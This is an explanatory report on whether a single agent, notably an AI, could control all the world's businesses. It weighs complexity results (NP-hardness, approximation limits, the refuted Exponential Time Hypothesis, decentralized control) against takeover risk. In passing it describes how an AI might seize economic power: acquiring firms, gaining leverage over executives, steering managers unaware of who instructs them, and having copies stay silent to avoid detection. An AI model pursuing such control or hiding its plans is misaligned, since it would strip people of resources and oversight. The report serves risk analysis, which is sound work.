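# Could One Agent Run All the World's Businesses? Computational Limits, Central Planning and the Historical Record

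## What it would mean to control every business

Under central planning, a single authority decides what each business makes, what inputs it uses, and who gets the output. Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether a government could plan a whole economy this way. In recent years, people debating artificial intelligence have similarly asked whether one AI agent, however intelligent, could run all the world's businesses at once.

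The question matters for catastrophic risk because an AI that ran the economy would decide who gets food, electricity, medicine and weapons. Anyone who objected to its goals would depend on it for the means to resist. A proof that no agent could run every business would rule out one way of gaining that kind of power. That would be good news, but limited, because an AI might do enormous harm without running any businesses. In this report, a planner is any single agent, whether a person, an institution or an AI, that decides for many businesses at once.

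The number of firms in the world has to be estimated, because nobody keeps a global register. *Two Trillion and Counting* (2010), a study by Peer Stein, Tony Goland and Robert Schiff for the International Finance Corporation and the consultancy McKinsey, estimated that developing countries had 365 to 445 million micro, small and medium-sized enterprises. Only 80 to 100 million of these were formal businesses. The rest were informal enterprises or people working for themselves without employees. Richer countries add tens of millions more, so the world total is above 100 million counting only formal firms and may approach half a billion counting informal ones too. The lower figure is probably the relevant one for a takeover, since a planner that controlled every registered company would have great power even without the informal businesses. A count of firms also leaves out the number of different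 products they make, which Soviet officials put at about 12 million in their economy alone.

### The argument in four steps

People who think the task impossible on computational grounds usually state the argument in a sentence or two. Written out, it runs:

1. Controlling all the world's businesses means solving one joint planning problem, the mathematical task of choosing all outputs and inputs together so as to maximise a stated goal within the available resources.
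2. That problem is NP-hard, or worse.
3. No agent, however intelligent, can solve such problems at the scale of the world economy.
4. So no agent could control all businesses coherently.

"Coherently" means that the parts of the plan fit together, so that the steel mill produces what the car plant needs and the car plant makes cars that somebody has a use for. The conclusion follows if "control" and "solve" keep the same meaning throughout the argument. The main question is whether they do, and it helps to start with what NP-hard means.

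Suppose a dairy's delivery van has to visit a number of shops and return to the depot by the shortest route. With 8 shops there are 40,320 possible orders, and a computer that checks a billion orders a second finishes almost at once. The same computer needs about 77 years for 20 shops and about 490 million years for 25. Finding the two shops that are closest together takes far less work. Checking every pair takes 190 comparisons for 20 shops and 499,500 for a thousand, so the work grows roughly as the square of the number of shops. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, and computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if such a method can solve it.

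The shortest-route problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. Most researchers believe none exists, but this remains an open question, known as P versus NP. NP-hardness alone does not establish that a problem requires exponential time, since a running time can grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size and still fall well short of exponential. Popular accounts often go beyond what is known. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, for instance, uses a route through eight errands around town as its example and says that improving the route requires exponential time. Small instances of NP-hard problems, including this one, can also be very easy to solve.

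A huge number of possibilities does not make a problem hard either. If the dairy buys from 200 farms and has three plants, there are about 10^95 ways to assign the farms to plants. But if each farm's milk can be split between plants, standard methods find the cheapest arrangement in polynomial time.

Most hardness proofs concern the worst case, the most difficult instance of a given size. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that, if P and NP differ, NP-hardness rules out a fast method that works on every instance, but someone may still solve a particular instance by exploiting a regularity in it. For example, if all the dairy's shops stand along one road, the best route is obvious however many shops there are.

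A planner can also settle for less than the best answer. An approximation is a method guaranteed to come within a stated distance of the best answer. For delivery routes, mathematicians have had one since the 1970s that never produces a route more than 50% longer than the shortest, provided that a detour never shortens a trip. A heuristic often works well but has no guarantee. One example is always driving to the nearest shop not yet visited. That rule sometimes produces poor routes, but many real deliveries are made using rules that are not much better.

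So anyone who argues that no agent can solve the planning problem because it is NP-hard must also show that the real economy is one of the hard instances and that a nearly optimal plan would not be good enough.

### Who argues this way

In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay against strong claims about AI danger, the investment firm Pebblebed argues that hard problems are so common in ordinary settings that they will limit any superintelligence, as they limit people. But some people run very large companies and countries despite these limits, so the fact that everyone faces them does not by itself tell us who will gain the most control.

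The economist Maymin (2026) makes a related but more formal argument in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP*. He asks why rival firms do not collude. To do so, they must find the prices that maximise their joint profit, distinguish cheating by a member from an ordinary swing in demand, and work out a punishment that makes cheating unprofitable. Maymin proves that each of these tasks is NP-hard in general, whereas a single firm's best response to its competitors' current prices is easy to compute under standard assumptions about demand. On this view, firms compete because they lack the computing power to collude. A planner that owned all the firms would have less need to police a cartel, but it would still have to solve the joint pricing problem.

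Maymin's pricing proof builds a market out of a logic puzzle. Each product can have a price of 0 or 1, standing for false or true, and each possible state of demand yields a profit only if the prices satisfy a corresponding clause of the puzzle, so finding the most profitable prices solves the puzzle. This shows that some conceivable markets are hard to price optimally. To extend the result to actual markets, Maymin assumes that the problem of detecting cheats is hard on the instances that arise in practice. He acknowledges that this assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, and argues that it holds for almost all markets, except where demand has a special structure such as sparsity, meaning that most products have no effect on most others. But we should expect sparsity in a world economy, where the price of cement in Peru, for example, has very little effect on shampoo sales in Norway.

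The evidence that Maymin cites presents a further difficulty. In experiments by Calvano and colleagues (2020), simple learning algorithms taught themselves to hold prices above the competitive level, and Fish and colleagues (2024) got similar behaviour from off-the-shelf language models. Maymin reads this as growing computing power moving markets from competition towards collusion, which would not reassure anyone worried about concentrated control. A simpler reading is that the algorithms found prices that were profitable enough, which did not require a general solution to an NP-hard problem.

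Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, relies on a different limit. In Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a January 2026 review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI extinction risk, he writes, "Computationally irreducible systems cannot be accurately and efficiently predicted." A system is computationally irreducible if nobody can find out what it will do faster than by letting it run. Chilson says market reactions and social dynamics are irreducible, and concludes that a superintelligence trying to steer civilisation would face the same uncertainty as human planners. Irreducibility makes it hard to forecast what a single option will lead to, whereas NP-hardness makes it hard to find the best of many options, and a planner could have either problem without the other. Irreducibility matters less to a planner that can watch what happens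 and correct course.

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that gains in computing power also make an economy more complex to plan. In Marginal Revolution's *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy?* (2018), he grants for the sake of argument that the computers of 2018 could have run a small economy of the year 1800, but a modern economy contains AIs that the planner would also have to account for. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, add that the planner would have to model every participant in real time, along with every other AI and that AI's models of the rest. One reader of Tabarrok's post replied that if the AI is the central planner, the other AIs will be its subordinates and will have to obey. Others answered that subordinates can still hide what they know. Their disagreement depends on whether the planner already commands the firms, which Tabarrok does not specify.

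Some opponents of planning do not rely on the computational argument. "The fundamental obstacle was never processing power or data collection," according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, which builds on the economist Friedrich Hayek's objection that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that the impossibility is conceptual because planning removes the entrepreneurs who set new goals, and no machine or committee can take their place. If these writers are right, a planner would fail even if P equalled NP. Their arguments are independent of the computational one, so a very fast algorithm for the planning problem would not refute them.

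Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes the most modest claim of the group and applies it directly to takeover. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* quotes his argument that taking over the world involves too many steps that require capital, contact with unpredictable systems, deliberately hidden knowledge, or passing through human oversight. His confidence rests on "the combination of them" rather than on a theorem, so his claim is harder to refute with a single counterexample but also harder to turn into a firm guarantee.

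### Acquisition, direction and steering

These writers do not all mean the same kind of control. The dairy in the earlier example now has 200 farms, three plants, 40 vans and a thousand shops.

Acquisition is gaining the legal or practical power to command a business. A planner might buy most of the dairy's shares or gain leverage over its chief executive. The dairy can then keep producing and delivering milk as before, without the planner having to work out how to do either. The obstacles to acquisition are money, law and the resistance of other people.

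Direction means deciding a business's detailed operations from the centre. In a dairy business, the planner chooses which farm supplies which plant, how much of the milk becomes cheese, what each van carries and the order of its stops. It also decides what to do when a pasteuriser breaks down. If the planner directs every other business as well, these choices interact with its decisions about the supply of diesel, cardboard and spare parts.

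Steering a business means setting its goals, limits or key inputs and leaving the rest to the people or systems inside it. A planner could give the dairy a profit target, cap its borrowing, forbid it to sell to certain customers, or control its electricity. This might take a few dozen decisions a year. The managers would still run the dairy using their local knowledge, and some might not know who was behind the instructions.

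The claim that control means solving one joint planning problem fits direction well but the other two badly. Some opponents of planning accept this limit. Martinelli says he is arguing against a plan that replaces the market in all its functions, not against a government's ability to influence parts of the economy by regulating prices or stimulating demand. Chilson, in Reason, does mean to rule out steering, in the wide sense of pushing events towards a chosen outcome, but irreducibility alone is not enough to do so. An owner who tells a company to stop supplying a rival does not need to forecast the whole economy to get the effect.

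Steering has its own weaknesses. Managers may misunderstand a target, or meet it on paper while doing something else, and a planner that sets few limits will get only rough obedience. These are problems of incentives and information, which a theorem about the time it takes to find the best plan does not measure.

### How good the control has to be

The word "solve" is also ambiguous. In its most demanding sense, it means finding the best possible plan. NP-hardness applies most directly to this standard, which Marginal Revolution adopts in claiming that an AI will never be able to "perfectly organize a modern economy". One commenter called that test unrealistically demanding. Another objected to the argument itself, arguing that people routinely use simplified models of complicated things and that a planner could model millions of equally capable AIs in less detail. Martinelli's standard is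 nearly as demanding. In a town of 1,000 people, each person must get the exact car, or the alternative to a car, that they would have chosen in a free market.

A lower standard is a plan as good as today's markets. The hardness results are a much weaker objection to this standard, because they apply to markets too. A market is a great many people and computers working in parallel, and if no agent can solve a problem of this size, it would be surprising if a few hundred million firms could solve it together. Maymin proved in an earlier paper, published in 2011, that prices can reflect all available information only if P equals NP. So if P and NP differ, both the planner and the market fall short of the ideal, and they have to be compared with each other. Another of Tabarrok's readers thought the planner would do worse, because many AIs at the edges of the economy will together know more than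 one equally strong AI at the centre. That may well be correct, but it is an argument about where information is held, and it would need evidence about how much is lost on the way to the centre.

A still lower standard, and the one that matters most for takeover, is a plan good enough to beat rivals. *It’s Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* uses this standard in replying to Ball that the worry is an AI that handles complex systems better than humanity does, which doesn't require perfect prediction. How demanding the standard is depends on the rivals. An essay on the computer science blog Windows on Theory objects to framing the contest as AI systems against humans alone, because the humans will have capable AI tools too. A planner would then have to outdo companies and governments that use those tools. But these rivals would also face hard planning problems, and a planner that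 had already acquired some of them could tolerate running its businesses somewhat worse than their former owners did.

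## Proofs that choosing the best plan is hard

Suppose a planner knows every firm's costs, stocks and capacities exactly, and every firm obeys its orders. No real planner has come close to either condition, but assuming both isolates the difficulty of the calculation, which is the subject of the argument from NP-hardness. Even this planner has a hard problem, because production can't always be divided into smaller amounts, as when a dairy must open a whole plant or none.

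### Fixed costs and indivisible plants

If firms could vary every input and output smoothly, and unit costs never fell as output rose, the planning problem would be convex, meaning that a mixture of any two workable plans would also be workable and would cost no more than the average of the two. The planner could then find the best plan by starting from any workable plan and making small improvements until no small change helped. Linear programming, the standard method for the simplest convex problems, runs in polynomial time.

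Fixed costs can stop a planner from finding the cheapest plan through small changes. Say two cheese plants each cost £10 million a year to keep open, plus £1 million for every thousand tonnes they make, and the region needs 10,000 tonnes. Any split of production between the two costs £30 million, while closing one and making everything at the other costs £20 million. A planner that shifts production a little at a time therefore sees no saving until one plant makes nothing and can close.

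Indivisible plants cause a similar problem. The average of "build at the port" and "build inland" is half a plant in each place, which is useless. With increasing returns, where the cost per tonne falls as a plant grows, concentrating production saves money, and there may be many places to do it. Each location gives a plan that no small change can improve, so the planner has to compare very different plans.

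Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, identifies non-convexity as the part of the computational case against planning that has held up. Other versions rely on counts of the operations needed to solve a plan of a given size, and better linear-programming methods have weakened those arguments. Ova still thinks the computational objection is weaker than its popularisers believe, and gives more weight to the difficulty of getting truthful information from firms, a problem an all-knowing planner would not have.

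### The reduction from set cover

Computer scientists usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by a reduction, which turns every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one. The known problem here is set cover, the task of finding the fewest groups in a collection that together include every item on a list. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that set cover is NP-hard.

Set cover becomes a planning problem if each item is a town that needs milk and each group is a site where the planner could open a plant. Every plant costs the same to open, costs nothing to run, and can supply all the towns in its group but no others. The cheapest plan that supplies every town therefore gives the smallest collection of groups that covers every item. Writing out this economy takes very little time, so a polynomial-time method for finding the cheapest plan would also solve set cover in polynomial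 time, and with it every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The general planning problem, with many goods, limited capacity and running costs, includes this simple economy as a special case, so it is at least as hard.

An obvious greedy rule, always opening the plant that can supply the most towns still without milk, can open more plants than necessary. Suppose there are six towns. Plant A can supply towns 1, 2 and 3, plant B can supply 4, 5 and 6, and plant C can supply 1, 2, 4 and 5. The rule opens C first because it serves four towns. It must then open A to supply town 3 and B to supply town 6, so it opens all three plants. The best plan opens only A and B.

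With three possible plants there are only eight plans to compare. With 300 there are about 2 × 10^90, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Faster computers barely help with checking them all, since a machine a million times faster could handle only about 20 more plants in the same time. The reduction is evidence that the problem is hard, because a method that always found the best plan in polynomial time would also settle P versus NP. A large number of plans does not by itself prove that a problem is hard, as the example of splitting milk between plants showed.

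### Worst cases and typical cases

So the second step of the argument is correct for a planner that directs every plant and wants the best possible plan. But it does not imply the third step, that no agent can solve such a problem at the scale of the world economy.

The proof concerns the worst case. *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026) traces the practice of judging methods by their worst case to a 1965 paper by the mathematician Jack Edmonds. Edmonds had a method for pairing up the points of a network and wanted to call it efficient. He asked for a limit on running time that held at every size, because he feared that someone might rig the comparison by planting a few unnaturally hard instances. But he also warned against letting a rigid criterion hold back practical methods that did not meet it.

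Many practical methods don't guarantee the best answer in every case. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which disputes the idea that complexity theory will keep AI weak, collects examples. The shortest-route problem is intractable in the worst case, yet researchers have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 stops. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one. Logistics companies use such methods every day to plan deliveries.

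The reduction from set cover has to allow any pattern of which plants can supply which towns, including a plant in Lima that can supply Oslo but not a port near Lima. In a real economy, most plants supply places near them, which may let a planner break the problem into pieces that hardly interact. If so, the planner might be able to find even the best possible plan for large parts of the economy. Nobody has proved that the world economy is one of the easy cases, though. Firms outside the planner's control might also try to make the problem harder, as attackers sometimes do when they feed a sorting program the inputs that slow it down most.

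### How close a guarantee can come

A planner could instead settle for an approximation, such as the plan the greedy rule produces. Suppose the best plan opens k plants. At every stage, those k plants could together supply all the towns that still lack milk, so at least one of them could supply at least 1/k of those towns. The greedy rule always picks a plant that serves at least as many. In the six-town example k is 2, so each new plant at least halves the number of towns without milk, and three plants are enough. In general, the rule opens at most about k × ln n plants, where n is the number of towns and ln is the natural logarithm. For a million towns, that is up to 14 times as many plants as necessary.

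Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved in 2014 that for set cover in general, it is NP-hard to guarantee a cover appreciably smaller than ln n times the smallest possible, where n is the number of items to be covered. So if P and NP differ, a planner cannot always make the problem tractable just by settling for a nearly optimal plan.

The cases where the greedy rule does badly tend to look contrived. In one example, there are 1,048,574 towns, two good plants that could each supply a different half of them, and 19 decoy plants. The largest decoy could supply one more town than either good plant, with its towns drawn equally from both halves. Each later decoy has the same one-town advantage among the towns that remain, down to a last decoy that supplies two. The greedy rule therefore opens all 19 decoys, although the two good plants could supply every town. A planner that first tried every pair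 of plants would find the right answer after checking at most 210 pairs.

Some restrictions on the problem also allow much better guarantees. If every town has exactly two possible plants, the planner can pick any unserved town, open both its plants, and repeat. The best plan must include at least one plant from each pair, and no two pairs share a plant, so this rule never opens more than twice as many plants as necessary. Computer scientists call this version vertex cover, and for years they suspected that nobody could guarantee a fixed limit lower than twice the best.

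The evidence for that limit was the unique games conjecture, which is about how hard it is to nearly satisfy a system of simple constraints on pairs of variables. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), on the blog Computational Complexity, computer scientist Lance Fortnow listed the conjecture among assumptions too strong for complete confidence. An OpenAI model proved it in October 2026, in one of 722 manuscripts that Fortnow describes in the same blog's *Open No More* (2026). The limit for vertex cover now depends only on P and NP being different.

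Good plans are also easier to find when shipping costs follow distances on a map. In that case, a method that Shi Li published in 2011 always finds a plan that costs at most 49% more than the cheapest one.

None of these guarantees is good enough for a planner that wants to match today's markets. An economy that spent 49% more than necessary on making and shipping its goods would be a poor one, and an economy with 14 times as many plants as it needed would be worse. But a guarantee has to cover every possible economy, including contrived ones, so it is not a good guide to the usual result. A planner may still find a nearly optimal plan for the economy it has, even though the limits on approximation rule out promising one in advance for every possible economy.

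### What solvers do

Companies that have to choose sites, schedules or routes usually use an integer-programming solver, a program that looks for the best plan when some of the choices must be whole numbers. The solver first works out the best plan with fractions allowed. Suppose a company wants to supply three towns with as few plants as possible, and has three possible plants, each able to supply a different pair of towns. The best fractional plan opens half of each plant, or one and a half in total, so a whole-number plan needs at least two. Any two of the plants can supply all three towns, so the solver can prove that two is the minimum without checking all eight possible plans.

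The fractions usually don't settle the matter, so the solver picks a plant and splits the problem into a case where it is open and a case where it is closed. It then calculates a lower limit on the cost of each. The solver can drop any case whose limit is above the cost of a plan it has already found, along with every plan in that case, which may be an enormous number. Simple deductions also help. In the six-town example, only A can supply town 3 and only B can supply town 6, so both must open. Together they serve every town, so this problem, which the greedy rule got wrong, needs no search.

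A solver that runs out of time still reports its best plan and its lower limit, and the gap between the two is the most the planner could be losing. Knowing this gap is far more useful than having a guarantee that holds for all economies. The 0.0474% for the world tour is such a gap. A planner with a small gap would fall short of the best possible plan but could easily do better than a market whose firms chose their plants separately.

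A problem's size alone is a poor guide to whether a solver will succeed. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions planning problems with millions of variables that people solve by translating them into logic. But in 1998, Gérard Cornuéjols and Milind Dawande published a set of tiny business problems that were extremely difficult for the standard solvers of the time. A company has two divisions and must assign each retailer to one of them so that both divisions get exactly equal sales of every product. Fifty retailers and six products are enough to make the problem hard if the sales figures are random numbers from 0 to 99. The difficulty comes from requiring an exact split. By a rough calculation, about one random assignment in a million puts all six products within one percentage point of an even split, and a laptop could find one in seconds.

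AI models have recently done well on a similar search problem. Finding a formal proof of limited length for a given theorem is NP-hard in general. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls an old joke that anyone who proved P = NP could use the result to collect the other prizes for famous open problems. AI has since proved many important theorems without a proof that P = NP. OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 solved 372 major open problems in mathematics, though that was under 10% of the problems the model had tried. So a heuristic can solve problems that no expert had solved while failing on most of those it tries. A planner could tolerate that failure rate more easily than a mathematician, because a search that stops short of the best plan still leaves a plan that works, whereas an unfinished proof is worth little.

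### Doing better than rivals

Gwern's essay also has a reply that does not depend on how well any particular method performs. He disputes every step of the argument that intelligent agents can solve only small instances of the NP-hard tasks they face, that the best agent therefore solves instances only slightly larger than its rivals do and gains only slightly more, and that the long-run effect is therefore small. Complexity theory ignores constant factors, so an agent with better code or more computers can be much faster than another, even if the difficulty grows just as steeply for both. A slight advantage can also matter a great deal if it decides who wins a contest, or if the winner can use its gains to win the next one.

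The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that robots bent on defeating humanity would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution, not a fast way to solve arbitrary NP problems. NP-hardness is almost irrelevant if the goal is to beat rivals, because they face the same limit.

Gwern's reply works best when two agents attempt the same task, but a planner that directs every firm in the world takes on a much larger task than any of its rivals. A dairy in Devon has to plan only for itself, while the planner has to make every firm's plans at once and fit them together.

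However, a planner with full information and obedient firms has an easy way to do at least as well as the market without finding the best plan. It can begin with the plan the firms are already following and change only what it can show to be an improvement. For example, it might close one of the two half-used cheese plants and leave everything else alone. It does have to respond to new events as fast as the firms did, which means doing about as much calculation as all their staff and computers do now, or leaving those people and machines to carry on with it. That is a lot of calculation, but the hardness proofs don't imply that the amount grows exponentially.

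So under these assumptions the planner can match today's markets and probably beat them. With poor information it might do much worse, because it would not know which changes were improvements, and a proof that P = NP would not supply the missing information.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Researchers used to rely on a conjecture about the logic problem 3-SAT, stronger than P ≠ NP, to argue that hard problems take exponential time. An instance of 3-SAT has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause lists up to three conditions, at least one of which must hold, for example "plant 4 is open, or plant 7 is open, or plant 9 is closed". The problem is to decide whether any setting of the variables satisfies every clause.

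Trying every setting of n variables takes 2^n steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method that takes about 1.618^n steps, multiplied by the length of the formula. For 300 variables, this reduces 2 × 10^90 to about 5 × 10^62, which is a large reduction but still far too many steps to be practical. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that such reductions have a limit. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), every method for 3-SAT would need at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero.

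In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that no such constant exists. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The method also counts the settings that satisfy the formula, which is harder than finding out whether any exist. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on October 16 with no human input, in 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output. Anthropic has a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

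Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives OpenAI's bound. For clauses of any fixed maximum length, the running time is a polynomial in the size of the formula, multiplied by 2 raised to a constant times n × log log n / √(log n), where n is the number of variables. The exponent becomes a tiny fraction of n only when n is extremely large. For a billion variables, with a constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, it is still about nine-tenths of n.

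In practice the gain is nil. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate when its algorithm stops trying every possibility. In the faster of its two versions, this happens only above 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a formula. The threshold for Anthropic's algorithm is above 10^10000 variables, according to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*. Both thresholds are for beating exhaustive search, which is a weak baseline. Working solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, in which the program guesses some values, follows the consequences until it reaches a contradiction, and records a new clause that stops it from repeating the mistake. Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will beat this technique.

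The theoretical loss is larger. Many papers had shown that some other problem must be slow to solve if ETH is true, and those arguments no longer establish that the problem is slow. For example, ETH implied that no method of finding k people in a social network who all know one another could be much faster than trying every group of k. SETH, a stronger version of the hypothesis, has also been disproved. It implied that the time needed to count the edits separating two texts must grow roughly as the square of their length. In 2016 Fortnow thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove SETH in the near future. The conclusions drawn from these hypotheses may still be true, but they now need other evidence.

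The new algorithm also applies to the plant problem, as long as no town has more than some fixed number of possible plants. Each plant becomes a variable, and each town becomes a clause requiring at least one of its plants to be open. Counting the open plants takes only a few extra variables per plant. The formula therefore has only a constant number of variables for each plant, and the algorithm finds the smallest workable set of plants in less than exponential time. This translation does not help when a town may have any number of possible plants, because splitting the long clauses can add too many variables. Fortnow describes a similar obstacle for the shortest-route problem. The best algorithm for that problem still takes roughly 2^n time, and the October results do not improve on it, because restating the problem as a 3-SAT formula makes it much larger.

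The reduction from set cover still shows that a polynomial-time method for planning would give one for every problem in NP, however fast anyone can solve 3-SAT. The new algorithms take less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, so they do not show that P equals NP. Optimal planning is still NP-hard, but the main conjecture supporting the claim that it must therefore take exponential time no longer holds.

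In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch gives a reason to think P ≠ NP is less likely to fall in the same way than narrower conjectures are. A polynomial-time method for the satisfiability problem would give one for every problem in NP, and he finds it hard to believe that all of them are easy. Many narrower conjectures tie together only 15 or 20 problems. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different, as Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). That result fits what most researchers expect of P and NP but does not settle whether they are different.

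Settling whether P equals NP might make little difference to a planner. A running time of n^1000 counts as polynomial, as Recht points out, but no computer could finish such a calculation for any economy worth planning. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow says he still believes that P and NP differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. But he allows that P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow to use, and that the two could differ while solvers and neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

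## Proofs about directing many separate decision-makers

A planner that directed the world's businesses would have to act through many people and machines, each with only part of the relevant information. A driver for the dairy knows which road is flooded, and a plant manager knows which pasteuriser is leaking. Even if they all pursue the planner's goals, it can be extremely hard to work out in advance what each should do with the information it has.

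### Shared and separate information

Computer scientists study this difficulty with a model called a Markov decision process. At each step a controller takes an action and collects a reward, and the state of the world changes with probabilities that depend on the action. The controller knows all the probabilities and rewards. It needs a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that gives the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) compare how hard it is to find such a policy depending on how much of the state the controllers see, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*.

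A single controller that always sees the state can find the best policy in polynomial time. It works out the best final action for every state, then the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

If the controller has only partial information about the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, at least when there are fewer steps than states. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. The known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case.

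With two or more controllers, each acting on its own clues, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if a solution is exponentially long. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no polynomial-time method can solve this problem in general. NP-hardness alone wouldn't prove this, because P might equal NP. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

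A small example shows how fast the number of policies grows. Two plant managers each choose between two actions at every step, and after each step each receives one of two signals. The first action comes before any signal, and each signal doubles the number of possible histories, so over five steps a manager could face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 histories. A policy picks one of the two actions for each history, so each manager has 2^31 policies, about 2 billion, and together they have 2^62 pairs of policies. A computer checking a billion pairs a second would take about 146 years to check them all. With ten steps there are 2^2046 pairs.

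If the managers pool their signals, there are even more policies, because there are 341 joint histories with four joint actions for each, or 2^682 policies in all. But the problem becomes easy, because the managers can work backward from the last step and find the best joint action for each history separately, which takes 1,364 comparisons. They can't do this with separate signals, since the right action for one manager depends on what the other will do after every history the other might have seen.

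The hardness proof uses this dependence. Bernstein and colleagues start from the puzzle of covering a huge square grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. They turn it into a control problem by picking two squares at random and showing one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its square, and both lose a point if the two tiles break a rule. Since neither knows which square the other saw, they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if their policies contain a correct tiling of the whole grid. For a grid about a million squares wide, showing the agents their squares takes 80 steps, but the tiling has about a trillion tiles. If the agents could tell each other which squares they had seen, they would only have to find two tiles that fit.

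In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) state that agents can generally control a system as well as possible if they share their observations. So if communication is instant and carries no penalty, the problem is the same as for a single controller. It takes polynomial time if the pooled observations reveal the state, and is PSPACE-complete if they may not. When messages carry a penalty, the agents must also decide which ones are worth sending, and Goldman and Zilberstein find that the worst case is then as hard as it was without communication. They also identify easier cases, including one in which no agent's actions affect what happens to the others and the rewards add up, so each agent can solve its own problem separately.

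This matters a great deal for an AI made of many connected copies. In a human company, communication takes time in meetings and reports and leads to misunderstandings, whereas the copies could easily share most of what they observe. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the world through optical fibre, which is fast enough for nearly all business decisions. Local equipment could handle the rest, such as controlling a bottling machine.

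Copies of an AI would still need to communicate to avoid the harder problem, because the NEXP result already assumes that all the agents share one goal and that a single planner writes all their policies in advance. Copies that had lost contact would face that problem, and so would copies that kept silent to avoid detection. Goldman and Zilberstein count the risk of revealing information to competitors among the costs of communication, and an AI hiding its plans would run that risk whenever its copies communicated.

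Connection doesn't make the planner's task easy, because "polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, and 100 firms that can each be in one of two conditions have about 10^30 joint states. The planner then faces the kind of problem described in the previous section, which is hard in the worst case but often manageable in practice. Without connection, settling for less than the best policy doesn't always help, because Goldman and Zilberstein report that even approximating the best joint policy can be as hard as any problem in NEXP. This is also a worst-case result, and many branches of a company do well enough with rules such as "order more milk when the tank is a quarter full".

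### Firms with goals of their own

A planner that owns only some firms, or that influences firms without directing them, must also deal with people who want different things. Economists usually analyse such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Suppose two dairies supply a town, and the price of milk in pence per litre is 120 minus their total output in thousands of litres. If we ignore costs, each dairy profits most by producing half the difference between 120 and the other's output. The equilibrium is 40 each, since half of 120 − 40 is 40. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random among their options.

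Finding an equilibrium can be hard even though one always exists. The problem belongs to a class called PPAD, whose standard problem is to find the end of a line. In a network of one-way roads, each junction has at most one road in and one road out, and you start at a junction with a road out but none in. The line from there must end somewhere, and you could find the end by following it, but if the junctions have m-bit names, the line can pass through as many as 2^m of them. PPAD contains every problem that a computer can translate into this one in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for the hardest problems in PPAD, which are called PPAD-complete, or proved that there isn't one. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2017) recounts that two groups of researchers proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete,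 even with two players.

Rubinstein's own result concerns approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small fixed amount by switching options. A known method finds one in about n^(log n) steps for two players with n options each. For 1,000 options, that is roughly 10^30 steps if we ignore constants. Rubinstein proved that if the fixed amount is small enough, no method can be much faster, assuming a hypothesis called "ETH for PPAD". This hypothesis is that solving the end-of-the-line problem takes time exponential in the size of the network's description, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

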